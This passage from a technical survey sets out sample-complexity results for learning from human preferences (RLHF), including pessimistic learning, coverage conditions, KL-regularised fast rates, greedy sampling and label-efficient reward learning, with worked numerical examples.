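Take a₃ as the reference in the four-option problem, so that v = 0. For a₄, the norm in the penalty is about 1, so the penalty shrinks like 1/√n. For a₁, the norm is about √n, which cancels the 1/√n in f, so the penalty never shrinks. With enough data, a₄ therefore gets the highest score. The same reasoning favors the good response in the example with 20 unusual responses. One win in one comparison is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a win probability as low as 5%, which means a reward of −2.9. The corresponding lower limit for the good response is about 0.88.

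The general guarantee has a short proof. With high probability the true θ is among those kept, so no policy's score exceeds its true value. The returned policy scores at least as high as the optimal policy π⋆. Its shortfall is therefore at most the difference between π⋆'s true value and π⋆'s score, which is at most twice π⋆'s penalty. Writing J(π) for expected reward without a KL penalty and Λ for ‖φ(π⋆) − v‖_{Σ⁻¹}, this gives

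J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ 2C · κ · Λ · √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

Uncertainty about bad policies does not affect this bound. The corresponding bound for a greedy policy has an extra term for how much the greedy choice is overrated, and this term does not vanish in the counterexample.

Up to constants, κ²Λ²d/ε² comparisons suffice for ε-optimality. With κ = 5, Λ = 2, d = 5 and ε = 0.1, this is 50,000 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also prove that every algorithm loses at least on the order of Λ√(d/n) on some problem with this Λ, so no algorithm can improve the dependence on d, n and Λ. Their lower bound does not contain κ, so it does not establish whether the factor κ² is necessary.

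The same rate holds for rankings. Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted them as if they were separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues show that this estimate also converges, where n is now the number of rankings rather than pairs. Fitting the probability of the whole ranking gives an estimate with smaller variance in the limit of large n.

### What the reference decides

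Pessimism does not help the learner determine whether a₁ is better than a₄, because almost all the evidence on that question comes from a single answer. If the first coordinate of θ⋆ were +1 instead of −1, a₁ would be the best option, with reward 1.1. The pessimistic learner with reference a₃ would still pick a₄ and get 1 less than that, whereas the greedy learner would be right 73% of the time. The theorem still holds because Λ is about √n in this case, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

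The choice of reference matters as much in the original problem. With a₂ as the reference, a₁ is the well-measured option, so the pessimistic learner picks it and loses 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v. In their counterexample that would be a₁ or a₂, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

A pessimistic learner therefore does about as well as the best policy that can be adequately compared with the reference using the data, and it doesn't do much worse than the reference itself. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) recommends using the distribution that produced one side of the comparisons as the reference, because the learned policy is then at least as good as the policy that generated the data. This guarantee is weak in the four-option problem, since the data come almost entirely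 from the two worst options.

### Two definitions of coverage

Coverage describes how well the data represent the responses that matter. In its simplest form it is a ratio of probabilities. Let μ(y | x) be the probability of response y to prompt x in the data. Single-policy coverage concerns only the optimal policy:

C(π⋆) = max over x and y of π⋆(y | x)/μ(y | x).

All-policy coverage is the largest such ratio over every policy the learner might return. In the example with 20 unusual responses, the data contain 2,040 responses, counting both sides of each comparison. The good response appears 1,000 times, so the single-policy ratio is 2.04. Each unusual response appears once, so the all-policy ratio is 2,040.

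Greedy learning needs all-policy coverage, because it may overrate, and so choose, any response that the data barely represent. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, by Chen and colleagues, calls this requirement often overly restrictive, particularly in high-dimensional problems. Language datasets cannot meet it, since almost every possible text is missing from any dataset. Pessimistic learning needs only single-policy coverage.

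Without even that, no general guarantee is possible. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) proves this with an example of three options. The data contain only the first, which has reward 0. Either the second option has reward 1 and the third has reward 0, or the reverse. The data are identical in both cases, so any algorithm loses at least 0.5 in one of them. The learner in this proof observes rewards directly, and a learner that sees only comparisons can do no better.

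### Why the data must cover differences

A comparison gives information about the difference between two options, so the data need to cover differences between feature vectors. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0), which differ by (0, 1). However often people compare them, the data contain no information about the first coordinate of θ, so the reward of either response alone remains unknown. But that coordinate adds the same amount to both rewards, so it does not affect which is better. If uncertainty is measured relative to a reference vector v, and v is the feature vector of one response, the uncertainty about the other is small. With v = 0 it is unbounded, and a pessimistic learner would have to penalise a response even though the data contain everything needed to compare it with the other.

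When each option has its own reward, the comparisons must not only cover each option but also link them all into one connected network. Suppose people compared A with B and C with D thousands of times each, and made no other comparisons. Each option makes up a quarter of the data, so every probability ratio is at most 4, but nobody can tell from the answers whether A is better than C.

Zhan and colleagues' definition works for any class of reward functions. For a candidate reward r, let Δ_r(y, y′) be the true gap between y and y′ minus the gap according to r. Their coefficient is

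C = max over r of E[Δ_r(y, y′)] / √(E_data[Δ_r(y, y′)²]),

or zero if that is negative. In the numerator, y comes from the policy that the learner wants to match and y′ from the reference. In the denominator, both come from the data. A large C means that some candidate reward fits the gaps in the data well and still gets the important gap badly wrong. Zhan and colleagues' algorithm keeps every reward function whose likelihood is close to the maximum and picks the policy with the best worst-case advantage over the reference. It needs about κ²C² log N/ε² comparisons, where N measures the size of the reward class and log N is about d for linear rewards. Zhan and colleagues say that the last step is computationally hard in general.

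If the two sides of each comparison are drawn independently, and one side's distribution serves as the reference, then C² is at most the single-policy probability ratio for the other side. Independent draws rule out the case of A, B, C and D, because every option is sometimes compared with every other. RLHF usually collects data this way, drawing two responses separately from the same model.

### Comparisons of whole trajectories

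In the episodic setting, data can cover single steps well but whole trajectories poorly. Suppose that at each of H steps, the optimal policy's action is half as likely in the data as under the optimal policy. The ratio of its probability under the optimal policy to its probability in the data is then 2 at each step, but the same ratio for a complete trajectory can be 2^H, which is about a million for H = 20.

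Zhan and colleagues prove that per-step coverage is not enough in general, even when the trajectory's reward is a sum over steps. For example, suppose an episode has two steps with two actions each, and half the trajectories in the data take action 0 twice while the other half take action 1 twice. Each action then appears half the time at each step. Suppose also that both of these trajectories have total reward 1. Action 0 might be worth 1 at the first step and action 1 worth 1 at the second, so that 0 followed by 1 earns 2. The reverse might also be true, which would make 1 followed by 0 the best choice. Comparisons between the two observed trajectories cannot distinguish these two possibilities, however many are collected.

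*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes from the lower bound that offline learning from preferences is strictly harder than offline learning from rewards. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that this conclusion depends on how the data were generated. They assume the policy that generated the data chose each action from the current state alone. In the two-step example, such a policy would produce all four combinations of actions, and comparing them would identify the better action at each step. They also assume the learner's value functions can represent every one-step update the algorithm makes.

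Under these conditions, their pessimistic algorithm needs about H⁴C/ε² trajectories when each trajectory has one numerical score, where C is the per-step ratio. They prove that no algorithm can avoid the H⁴/ε² dependence, even when C is at most 2 and the transitions are known and deterministic. Giving a single score at the end instead of a reward at every step multiplies the number of trajectories needed by H. With preferences, the number depends on H and C in the same way, up to constants of the preference model. Those constants may be large. For example, κ in Zhan and colleagues' bound can grow exponentially with H when whole trajectories are compared.

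Ren and Xie's result requires a trajectory's reward to be the sum of its steps' rewards. If a trajectory succeeds only when every step succeeds, as in a mathematical proof, an offline learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even with good per-step coverage.

Zhan and colleagues also analyse comparisons between single actions, where the person judges each action by the total reward that would follow if all later actions were optimal. The reward range that determines κ is then the most that one action can gain or lose, which can be much smaller than the range for whole trajectories. But the person has to foresee the best continuation after each action.

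### Stronger coverage for more general rewards

Most reward models are neural networks, and linear theory covers at best their last layer. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound includes a term from the reward function's curvature that does not vanish as n grows. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes that term. Its error bound goes to zero at the rate √(d/n) and holds without pessimism.

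This result requires a strong assumption. Each comparison has a gradient of the reward gap with respect to the model's d parameters, and the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of these gradients must be positive, so that the comparisons provide information about every direction in parameter space. This condition resembles all-policy coverage, which is why greedy estimation is safe here. But n comparisons can cover at most n directions, so a reward model with a billion trainable parameters would need at least a billion comparisons to satisfy it. The assumption is more plausible when a developer trains only a few thousand parameters on top of a fixed network.

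Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, argue that such conditions rarely hold in high dimensions and replace them with a weaker assumption, feature coverage. It requires only that the part of any feature vector outside the span of the training features shrinks as the number of training prompts, n, grows. If the features of real text occupy a small part of the space, the training data need to span only that part. Under feature coverage, the trained policy's shortfall in the KL-regularised objective falls like n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. The proof relies on algorithmic stability, meaning that replacing one training prompt barely changes the policy's performance on any other prompt.

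Here n is the number of prompts, and the learner has access to the true reward of every response. The result therefore covers how well a policy generalises from training prompts to new ones, but not the error from learning the reward from comparisons. Li and colleagues also assume that the feature vectors of all possible responses to a prompt are linearly independent. In d dimensions this allows at most d responses per prompt, far fewer than a language model can produce.

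### How fresh samples improve coverage

A developer who can collect a second batch of comparisons can use it to improve poor coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies iterative DPO, in which each new batch compares responses from the latest policy.

Coverage here means that the target policy's feature covariance is at most C times the sampling policy's in every direction. If the sampling policy's parameters lie within a distance r of the target's, C is at most e^(2r). This limit falls from about 22,000 at r = 5 to 7.4 at r = 1 and 1.2 at r = 0.1. The first batch of comparisons only has to bring the policy somewhat closer to the target. The next batch then comes from a policy with better coverage, so the same number of comparisons gives a more accurate estimate.

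Kim and colleagues prove that a learner that samples only from the initial policy can need on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reach a parameter error of ε. Repeated on-policy sampling needs about the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε), where R bounds the initial distance. With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and the dimension, on-policy sampling needs about 39,000 comparisons instead of a million.

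The saving requires each batch to exceed a threshold proportional to the initial C, since otherwise the first update may not approach the target at all. Kim and colleagues also assume that the target belongs to a linear softmax class, that its responses vary in every feature direction, and that β is of order 1/R. In a variant, they draw half of each batch from a distribution designed in advance to spread comparisons over all informative directions. This variant needs only two rounds of about dR²/ε² comparisons each, and its bound does not depend on the initial coverage, but computing the distribution requires solving a separate problem for every prompt.

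### Which reward classes are learnable

In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask for which classes of reward functions some finite amount of data is enough for a learner to succeed. In their setting, every response is either good or bad. The training data consist of prompts, each with k correctly labeled responses drawn from the reference policy. For a new prompt, the learner sees k fresh responses and must select a good one.

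Hanneke and colleagues prove that a reward class is learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. To define this dimension, take a list of items, each with a prompt and two responses to it. The class shatters the list if, for every way of choosing a winner in each pair of responses, some reward function in the class rates all the winners good and all the losers bad. The alignment dimension is the length of the longest list the class can shatter. If the class can shatter arbitrarily long lists, the winners of the pairs in the training data give no information about the other pairs in the list.

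This dimension can be finite even when the reward is impossible to learn. Suppose a response is good when a linear score of its d features exceeds a threshold, and the threshold varies arbitrarily between prompts. No amount of data determines the threshold for a new prompt. But two responses to the same prompt have the same threshold, so if one is good and the other bad, the good one has the higher score. The alignment dimension is therefore at most d.

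Hanneke and colleagues' algorithm learns a comparator that needs to be right only when exactly one of two responses is good. It then compares the k candidates in a tournament and returns the one with the most wins. If the comparator makes no mistakes on such pairs, every good response beats every bad one and ends with more wins. If the reference policy gives a good response 10% of the time and the target error rate ε is 10%, then k = 30 candidates suffice, and the number of training prompts is on the order of k²/ε = 9,000 times the dimension, up to logarithmic factors.

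The tournament also succeeds in an example where pessimism fails. Each prompt has two possible responses. The first is always good and the second may be good or bad, except at one unknown prompt where the roles are reversed. The alignment dimension is 1. At a new prompt, each response is bad under some reward function that fits the data, so a pessimistic learner rates both as bad and has no basis for choosing. Fitting a reward function and then maximising it can fail too, because the fitted function may rate the second response as good at every new prompt. A comparator can learn that the first response is almost always the safer choice.

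The theorem assumes that the labels contain no errors and, in place of coverage, that the reference policy gives a good response with at least some fixed probability for essentially every prompt. Hanneke and colleagues leave open which classes are learnable when rewards are graded and people report only which of two responses they prefer.

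## Faster learning when the policy must stay near a reference model

Most of the bounds so far grow like 1/ε². The KL penalty can reduce this to 1/ε, so halving the error only doubles the number of comparisons. The penalty limits how far the policy can move from the reference, and it ensures that small errors in the estimated reward reduce performance only slightly.

### A limit on how far the policy can move

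Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the tilt formula for the best policy, the multiplier exp(r(x, y)/β) then lies between 1 and e^(1/β). So does Z(x), which is the multiplier's average under the reference. Whatever the reward function, the tilted policy π therefore satisfies

e^(−1/β) ≤ π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ≤ e^(1/β).

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* builds its analysis on this bound. With β = 1, if the reference gives a response 1% of the time, every candidate for the best policy gives it between 0.37% and 2.7% of the time. Samples from the reference therefore include the responses that the best policy gives, at roughly the same rates. Without the penalty, the best policy may always give a response that the reference almost never produces.

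The protection weakens quickly as β falls. At β = 0.1 the limit is a factor of e^10, about 22,000.

### Why small reward errors cost little

Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference and one is better by 0.01, but the learner estimates that it is worse by 0.01. Without a penalty, the learner always gives the worse response and loses 0.01. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives the better response 52.5% of the time and the learner gives it 47.5% of the time, so the loss in J_β is only 0.0005. If the true and estimated gaps are both halved, the loss without a penalty halves, but the loss with the penalty falls to a quarter.

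The general formula follows from the identity in the first section, by which a policy's shortfall is β times its KL divergence from the optimum. Let Δ be the estimated reward minus the true one, and let π̂ be the policy obtained by tilting the reference with the estimate. Then log(π̂/π_β) equals Δ/β minus a constant for each prompt. For small errors the KL divergence is half the variance of this quantity, so the shortfall is about Var(Δ)/(2β). Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove a bound that holds for errors of any size:

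J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · E[Δ(x, y)²],

where y comes from a policy π′ that tilts the reference by some mixture of the true and estimated rewards. Because π′ is also a tilted policy, the ratio limit applies to it, and the two steps combine into

J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (e^(1/β)/β) · E_ref[Δ(x, y)²].

When the data are comparisons, Δ excludes the constant for each prompt that comparisons can't determine. Maximum likelihood on n comparisons of responses from the reference model gives a mean squared error of about (log N)/n, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The shortfall therefore shrinks as 1/n. Zhao and colleagues point out that earlier analyses bounded the shortfall by the average size of the error instead of the mean squared error, which gives a rate of only 1/√n.

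### When the faster rate begins

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm there is a problem in which reaching a shortfall of ε takes at least on the order of

min{log N/(βε), log N/ε²}

samples. This holds for numerical ratings and for comparisons, even when the reference covers all responses well.

The two-response example shows where the first term comes from. If a learner ignores a reward gap g and gives both responses equally often, it loses about g²/(8β). For β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, this loss exceeds ε only when g is above about 0.03, whereas without a penalty the learner would have to detect gaps of about 0.001. Detecting a gap of g takes on the order of 1/g² comparisons, so detecting the gap at which the loss equals ε, where g² = 8βε, takes on the order of 1/(8βε).

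The first term is smaller only when ε is below β. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are 1,000 log N and 10,000 log N, so the penalty can save a factor of ten. At ε = 0.1 they are equal, and for any larger ε the lower bound is the same as without a penalty.

Zhao and colleagues come close to the lower bound by collecting data in two stages:

1. Collect comparisons of responses from the reference policy, fit a reward model, and tilt the reference with it.
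2. Collect comparisons of responses from this intermediate policy, refit on all the data, and tilt the reference again.

The first stage only has to bring the reward error below about β for every response, and most of the accuracy comes from the second stage. After the first stage, the intermediate policy's probabilities are within a factor of e⁴ (about 55) of those that matter for the final policy, however small β is.

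A number D measures coverage. If two candidate reward functions have a mean squared difference of s under the reference model, their squared difference on any single response is at most D²s. Ignoring log N and a factor e^(R_max) from the link function, the first stage needs about D²/β² comparisons and the second about 1/(βε). With D² = 1,000, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the first stage needs 100,000 comparisons and the second 10,000. If D² multiplied the second term instead of the first, the total would be about 10 million. In simulations with five responses, the two-stage method had a much smaller shortfall than a method that drew the same number of samples from the reference model alone.

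### Greedy sampling

The ratio limit also suggests that a learner can do without deliberate exploration. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* analyses an algorithm that starts with the reference as its policy and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from the reference.
2. Ask a person which response is better.
3. Refit the reward model by maximum likelihood on all comparisons so far.
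4. Tilt the reference with the fitted reward to get the next policy.

"Greedy" means that the learner uses its estimate without adding a bonus for uncertainty. The policy still explores because it samples its responses at random. The learner needs no confidence sets, which often take a lot of computation outside simple models.

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* gives a short proof that regret grows logarithmically. By the quadratic bound, the loss in round t is at most 1/β times the mean squared reward error under a tilted policy. All earlier policies were also tilted, so their probabilities differ from this one's by a factor of at most e^(2/β). The errors on data from earlier rounds sum to at most about log(NT), so their average is at most about log(NT)/t. The loss in round t is therefore at most of order (e^(2/β)/β) · log(NT)/t, and summing 1/t over T rounds gives about log T.

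The penalty lets greedy learning work offline as well, with on the order of 1/ε comparisons, even though greedy learning failed badly on a fixed dataset in the last section. In the example with 20 unusual responses, about five of them win their only comparison by luck. Suppose the reference model produces each of them as often as they appear in the data, once in 2,040 responses, and estimated rewards span at most 2 units. With β = 1, tilting can raise a probability at most 7.4-fold, so these five make up at most about 2% of the policy's responses. With β = 0.1, the limit is 485 million-fold, so the penalty offers no protection.

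### Can the exponential constant be removed?

The theorems in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* state the online regret as e^(1/β) times the eluder dimension times log(NT/δ). At β = 0.1, the exponential is about 22,000. The detailed proof gives a looser bound, whose constant is 4e times the factor e^(2/β)/β mentioned earlier, or about 53 billion at the same β. Regret is at most 2 per round, so the proved bound is uninformative for at least the first 26 billion rounds.

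The offline theorem has a similar constant. It requires 6e^(2/β + 1) · C · log(N/δ)/(βε) comparisons, where C measures how well the data cover the reference policy and equals 1 if the responses come from that policy. At β = 0.1 and C = 1, this is about 8 × 10^10 · log(N/δ)/ε. A bound of log(N/δ)/ε² would be smaller for every ε above about 10^(−11).

The exponential in 1/β is not inherent in the learning problem. Zhao and colleagues' two-stage method avoids it when D is finite. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* proves that an optimistic algorithm, which adds an uncertainty bonus, also avoids it. That algorithm's regret is of order min{d/β, √(dT)}, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the eluder dimension. Greedy sampling has the better bound only if e^(2/β) · log T is below d. For T = 10,000 rounds, this requires d to be above about 70 when β = 1 and in the billions when β = 0.1.

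Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, remove the exponential factor in the regret of greedy sampling by assuming diverse features. Their learner draws the second response from an exploration policy that covers every direction of a d-dimensional feature space, and C_min measures how well the policy covers the worst-covered direction. The regret is of order κd⁴(log T)²/(βC_min), or d²√(κT/C_min) up to logarithms if that is smaller. Since 1/C_min is at least d, the factor d⁴/(βC_min) is at least 31,250 for d = 5 and β = 0.1. For the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, it is at least 10^19. The result holds for any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so fast rates are not specific to the KL divergence.

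No algorithm can avoid the logarithm and a factor of 1/β in its worst-case regret. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that with K options and numerical rewards, every algorithm has regret of at least order (K/β) · log(β²T/K) on some problem when β is at least √(K/T). With K = 10 and β = 0.1, this bound applies after about 1,000 rounds. When β is much smaller than √(K/T), the lower bound is close to the classical √(KT).

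Nobody has shown whether an exponential dependence on 1/β is unavoidable for greedy sampling. The experiments in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* could hardly settle the question, because they used β between 1/3 and 1, where e^(1/β) is at most about 20. Greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimism in those experiments. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* tested values from β = 2 down to 0.0005 on a problem with three prompts and three responses. Greedy sampling did substantially better under strong and moderate penalties, but optimism overtook it as the penalty weakened, so some deterioration is real. However, this learner observed numerical rewards for one response at a time, so it could stop trying a response it had underrated. The comparison algorithm draws its second response from the reference, which keeps underrated responses in the data.

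### Learning only which response is best

Regret in J_β depends on whether the learner assigns the right probability to every response. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, considers only whether the fitted reward ranks the best response first. The measure is temperature-zero regret, which is the true reward of the best response minus that of the response the fitted reward ranks highest. Only the evaluation changes, so the learner still collects comparisons with its randomised policy.

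Kang assumes that the best response beats every other by at least a fixed margin. A reward function that picks a wrong response then predicts people's choices noticeably worse than the true one does. Let γ be the smallest such difference in average log-likelihood. After n comparisons, the chance that a wrong function has the best fit falls like e^(−cn), with c proportional to γ². On the order of log(1/ε) comparisons between responses sampled from the reference model are therefore enough for an expected temperature-zero regret of ε. In the online setting, the total temperature-zero regret stays bounded however long the learner runs.

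These rates contain large constants. Suppose the learner must decide which of two responses is better, the true reward gap is 0.1, and the rival reward function reverses it. If the reference model produces each response half the time and rewards are at most 1 in size, Kang's formula gives 1/c of about 150 million, which is the number of comparisons needed to reduce the error bound by a factor of 2.7. If the model produces each response only 1% of the time, that number is about 10^15. The online bound also depends exponentially on 1/β, and at β = 0.1 it exceeds 10^37 times the largest reward gap.

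The margin condition is hard to justify for language models. They give some probability to practically every text, so the best answer would have to beat all its own paraphrases, including one with a single comma moved. Even with a margin of 0.1, people would have to choose the best answer over each paraphrase at least 52.5% of the time. Kang defends the condition as a restriction to differences that people can reliably notice, and interprets it as applying to a set of candidate responses. The condition is plausible when a system chooses among a few distinct answers, but much less so when it chooses among all possible texts.

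The theorem also requires the margin for every reward function in the learner's class. If adjusting parameters can gradually change one function in the class into another that favours a different response, the top two responses must tie at some point, which violates the condition. A linear model or neural network with freely adjustable parameters can therefore satisfy the condition only if every parameter setting gives the same best response, which leaves nothing to learn. A finite list of candidate functions can avoid this problem.

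Kang's experiments use a class that violates the condition, as the paper acknowledges, but the true reward has a margin. Kang drew random problems with six responses and 20,000 prompts until the best response led by at least 0.2 on every prompt, which took 47 draws. Online, the temperature-zero regret fell to almost zero well before round 100. Offline, an exponential curve fitted the decline better than 1/n over the first 1,000 comparisons. This suggests that a margin for the true reward alone may be enough, at least in small problems.

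### When the true reward lies outside the class

All these results assume realizability. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It measures misspecification by ζ, the largest error that the best function in the class makes on any prompt and response. The algorithm fits the rewards by regression, adds a bonus that allows for both uncertainty and ζ, and tilts the reference policy toward responses with a high total. Its regret bound has a term for ζ and reduces to the earlier guarantee when ζ is zero.

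If the mismatch leaves the learner with a function that is wrong by at most ζ everywhere, the quadratic formula indicates a loss of at most ζ²/(2β) per round. For ζ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, that is 0.0125, compared with up to 2ζ = 0.1 without a penalty. More data cannot remove this loss, so over many rounds regret can grow in proportion to T instead of log T. The advantage over the unpenalised case disappears once ζ reaches 4β.

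Hong and colleagues assume that the learner observes numerical rewards and knows ζ in advance. A developer would rarely know ζ, and because it is a worst case, it is large if every candidate function is badly wrong on even one strange text. Their theorem for multi-step episodes also assumes that the confidence bounds are valid.

### Near the optimum but far from a high reward

The fast rates for J_β all bound the gap to the regularised optimum, which can itself have a low reward. In the earlier example, the reference gives the only good response once in e^20 draws. Suppose that response has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. At β = 0.1, tilting multiplies the odds of the good response by e^10, so the regularised optimum gives it about once in 22,000 responses. The untrained reference is within 0.000005 of that optimum in J_β. A learner can therefore meet an accuracy target of 0.000005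 by returning the reference, without collecting any data, and still almost never give the good response.

A smaller β fixes this but loses the faster rate. If the reference gives the best response with probability p, the regularised optimum's expected reward is at most β log(1/p) below the maximum. To get within 0.1 of the maximum in this example, a developer could allow 0.05 for the penalty and 0.05 for learning error. That requires β = 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The allowed learning error is then 20 times β, so the lower bound is log N/ε² again. The faster rate helps a developer who has a reason to keep β fixed, such as distrust of the reward model on responses unlike the reference's.

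## Collecting experience and human labels separately

In the online algorithms of the last section, every round uses a comparison, so the number of human labels grows with the amount of experience. A robot or a game-playing agent may need millions of episodes to learn where its actions lead, and people can't judge them all. But the learner needs human labels only to learn the reward, and can explore the environment without them. If the reward is simple, a limited number of labels might be enough, no matter how hard the environment is to explore.

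Wang and colleagues leave exploration to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and ask people only about trajectories whose reward is still unclear. They reject asking about every trajectory because the human workload would grow with the number of episodes, and training would stop for each answer. They also reject learning the whole reward function before reinforcement learning begins, as Ouyang and colleagues did, because without good existing data, collecting suitable trajectories is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself.

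### The preference-to-reward interface

Their preference-to-reward interface supplies the numbers that the algorithm would normally receive as rewards. It starts with a confidence set that contains every reward function in the class. It also runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory, τ₀, as a fixed standard of comparison. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface does the following:

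1. If it has returned a number for τ before, it returns the same number.
2. Otherwise it computes r(τ) − r(τ₀) for every reward function r in the confidence set. If the largest and smallest values differ by less than 2ε₀, it returns any one of them, and nobody has to answer a question.
3. If they differ by more, people compare τ with τ₀ m times. The interface turns the share of wins into a reward gap by inverting the link function, and returns that gap.
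4. After such a query, it removes every reward function whose squared errors on the labelled trajectories add up to more than ε₀²/4.

Suppose the reward is linear in two features, and people have already judged two trajectories whose features differ from those of τ₀ by (1, 0) and (0, 1). A third trajectory differs from τ₀ by (1, 1), so its reward gap from τ₀ is the sum of the other two gaps. Any two functions still in the confidence set differ on this sum by at most 1.41ε₀, which is below the threshold. The algorithm can therefore keep visiting trajectories like the third one without requesting another label.

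The theorem about this interface depends on how much error the algorithm can tolerate. Wang and colleagues call an algorithm g(ε)-robust if it still finds an ε-optimal policy when the reward of every trajectory is wrong by up to g(ε). Suppose that such an algorithm needs C episodes, that the true reward lies in the class, and that the link function is known and has a slope of at least 1/κ. Their Theorem 4 states that with ε₀ = g(ε)/2, the algorithm still needs only C episodes, and people have to answer

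Õ(κ²d²/g(ε)²)

comparisons, where d is the eluder dimension of the reward class.

One factor of d comes from the number of trajectories people have to judge. A query happens only if two functions in the confidence set differ by at least 2ε₀ on τ, so at least one of them is wrong by ε₀ or more even though it fits all the earlier labels. By the definition of the eluder dimension, this can happen at most d times. The other factor of d comes from repeating each comparison. If the errors of the d labels add up to too much, the interface discards the true reward function, so each label has to be accurate to about ε₀/√d. This takes on the order of κ²d/ε₀² comparisons of the same pair. The repeats are tedious, but people can do them in parallel, and training pauses at most d times.

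### Why the labels can outnumber the episodes

For a table of S states and A actions, d is about SA. Any algorithm for this case tolerates an error of ε/(4H) in each step's reward, because such errors change a policy's value by at most ε/4 over H steps. Wang and colleagues therefore find that, with a standard tabular algorithm, about H³SA/ε² episodes and κ²H²S²A²/ε² comparisons of single steps are enough.

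In a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, κ is about 5. For ε = 1, which is a tenth of the highest possible total reward, the bounds are 20,000 episodes and a million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. The episodes contain 200,000 steps, so the bound allows five comparisons per step. The bound on comparisons exceeds the bound on episodes whenever κ²SA is larger than H. Wang and colleagues are right that the number of queries does not scale with the sample complexity, but it can still be large.

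The figure of a million is so high partly because it comes from applying a general method to a table. The entries of a table are independent, so a learner could measure each of the 20 rewards separately to within ε/H. That takes κ²H²SA/ε² comparisons, or 50,000 in this example, which is still more than the number of episodes.

The interface is much more useful when the environment is large and the reward is simple. With 10,000 states, 10 actions and a reward that is linear in 5 features, the episode bound rises to 100 million, but the query bound is only about 62,500. Adding states would increase the episode bound but not the query bound.

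These figures are for comparisons of single steps. For whole trajectories of 10 steps, κ is about 22,000 instead of 5, so the factor κ² is nearly 20 million times larger. The choice of τ₀ does not help, because a trajectory from a random policy is usually worse than the one it is compared with.

The environment can also affect the number of labels through the tolerance g. GOLF, an algorithm for large state spaces, tolerates errors of about ε/(H√D), where D measures the complexity of the environment and of the value functions the algorithm uses. The query bound is then κ²Dd²H²/ε², which grows with the difficulty of the environment. For algorithms whose tolerance is unknown, Wang and colleagues give a general conversion that guarantees g = 1/C, where C is the number of episodes. The bound in Theorem 4 then becomes κ²d²C², which grows with the square of the number of episodes.

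Wang and colleagues attribute some of the queries to treating the reinforcement learning algorithm as a black box. They also modify one such algorithm, OMLE, to fit the reward directly to the comparisons and ask for one comparison per round. With the black-box interface, OMLE needs about κ²d³/ε² queries. The modified version replaces d³ with H²d log N, where N is the number of candidate reward functions, but people have to keep answering while the algorithm learns how the environment works, which adds a term that depends on the environment to the query bound.

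### Exploring before anyone answers a question

Other algorithms separate the two kinds of data by collecting them at different times. The algorithms in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) and *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) finish exploring before they collect any labels. The algorithm in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) alternates between labelling and long stretches of training with a fixed reward model.

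| | Collected first | Question to the person | Number of labels | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REGIME (Zhan and colleagues) | A model of the environment, then all pairs of trajectories | Which trajectory is better? | κ²d²/ε², times a power of H | Reward linear in d known features; Bradley–Terry answers |
| Kong and Yang | Trajectories that cover the environment | Is this action good or bad? | Hd²/Δ² | Reward 0 or 1 at each step; answers correct with probability above 1/2 + Δ |
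| PO-RLHF (Du and colleagues) | In each phase, a sample showing where earlier policies went | Is this trajectory better than one from a baseline policy? | About 1/T of all trajectories, for T policy updates per phase | Linear or neural reward; Bradley–Terry answers; a suitable baseline policy |

REGIME first explores without a reward until its model of the environment can predict any policy's average behavior. It then uses the model to find the two policies whose expected features differ most in directions that the pairs chosen so far do not cover. It repeats this search N times, runs each pair of policies once in the real environment, and shows people all N pairs of trajectories in one batch. It then fits a reward to their answers by maximum likelihood and plans a policy for that reward. Since no answer affects the choice of pairs, people can label them in parallel. The developer can reuse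 the trajectories for any other task whose reward is linear in the same features.

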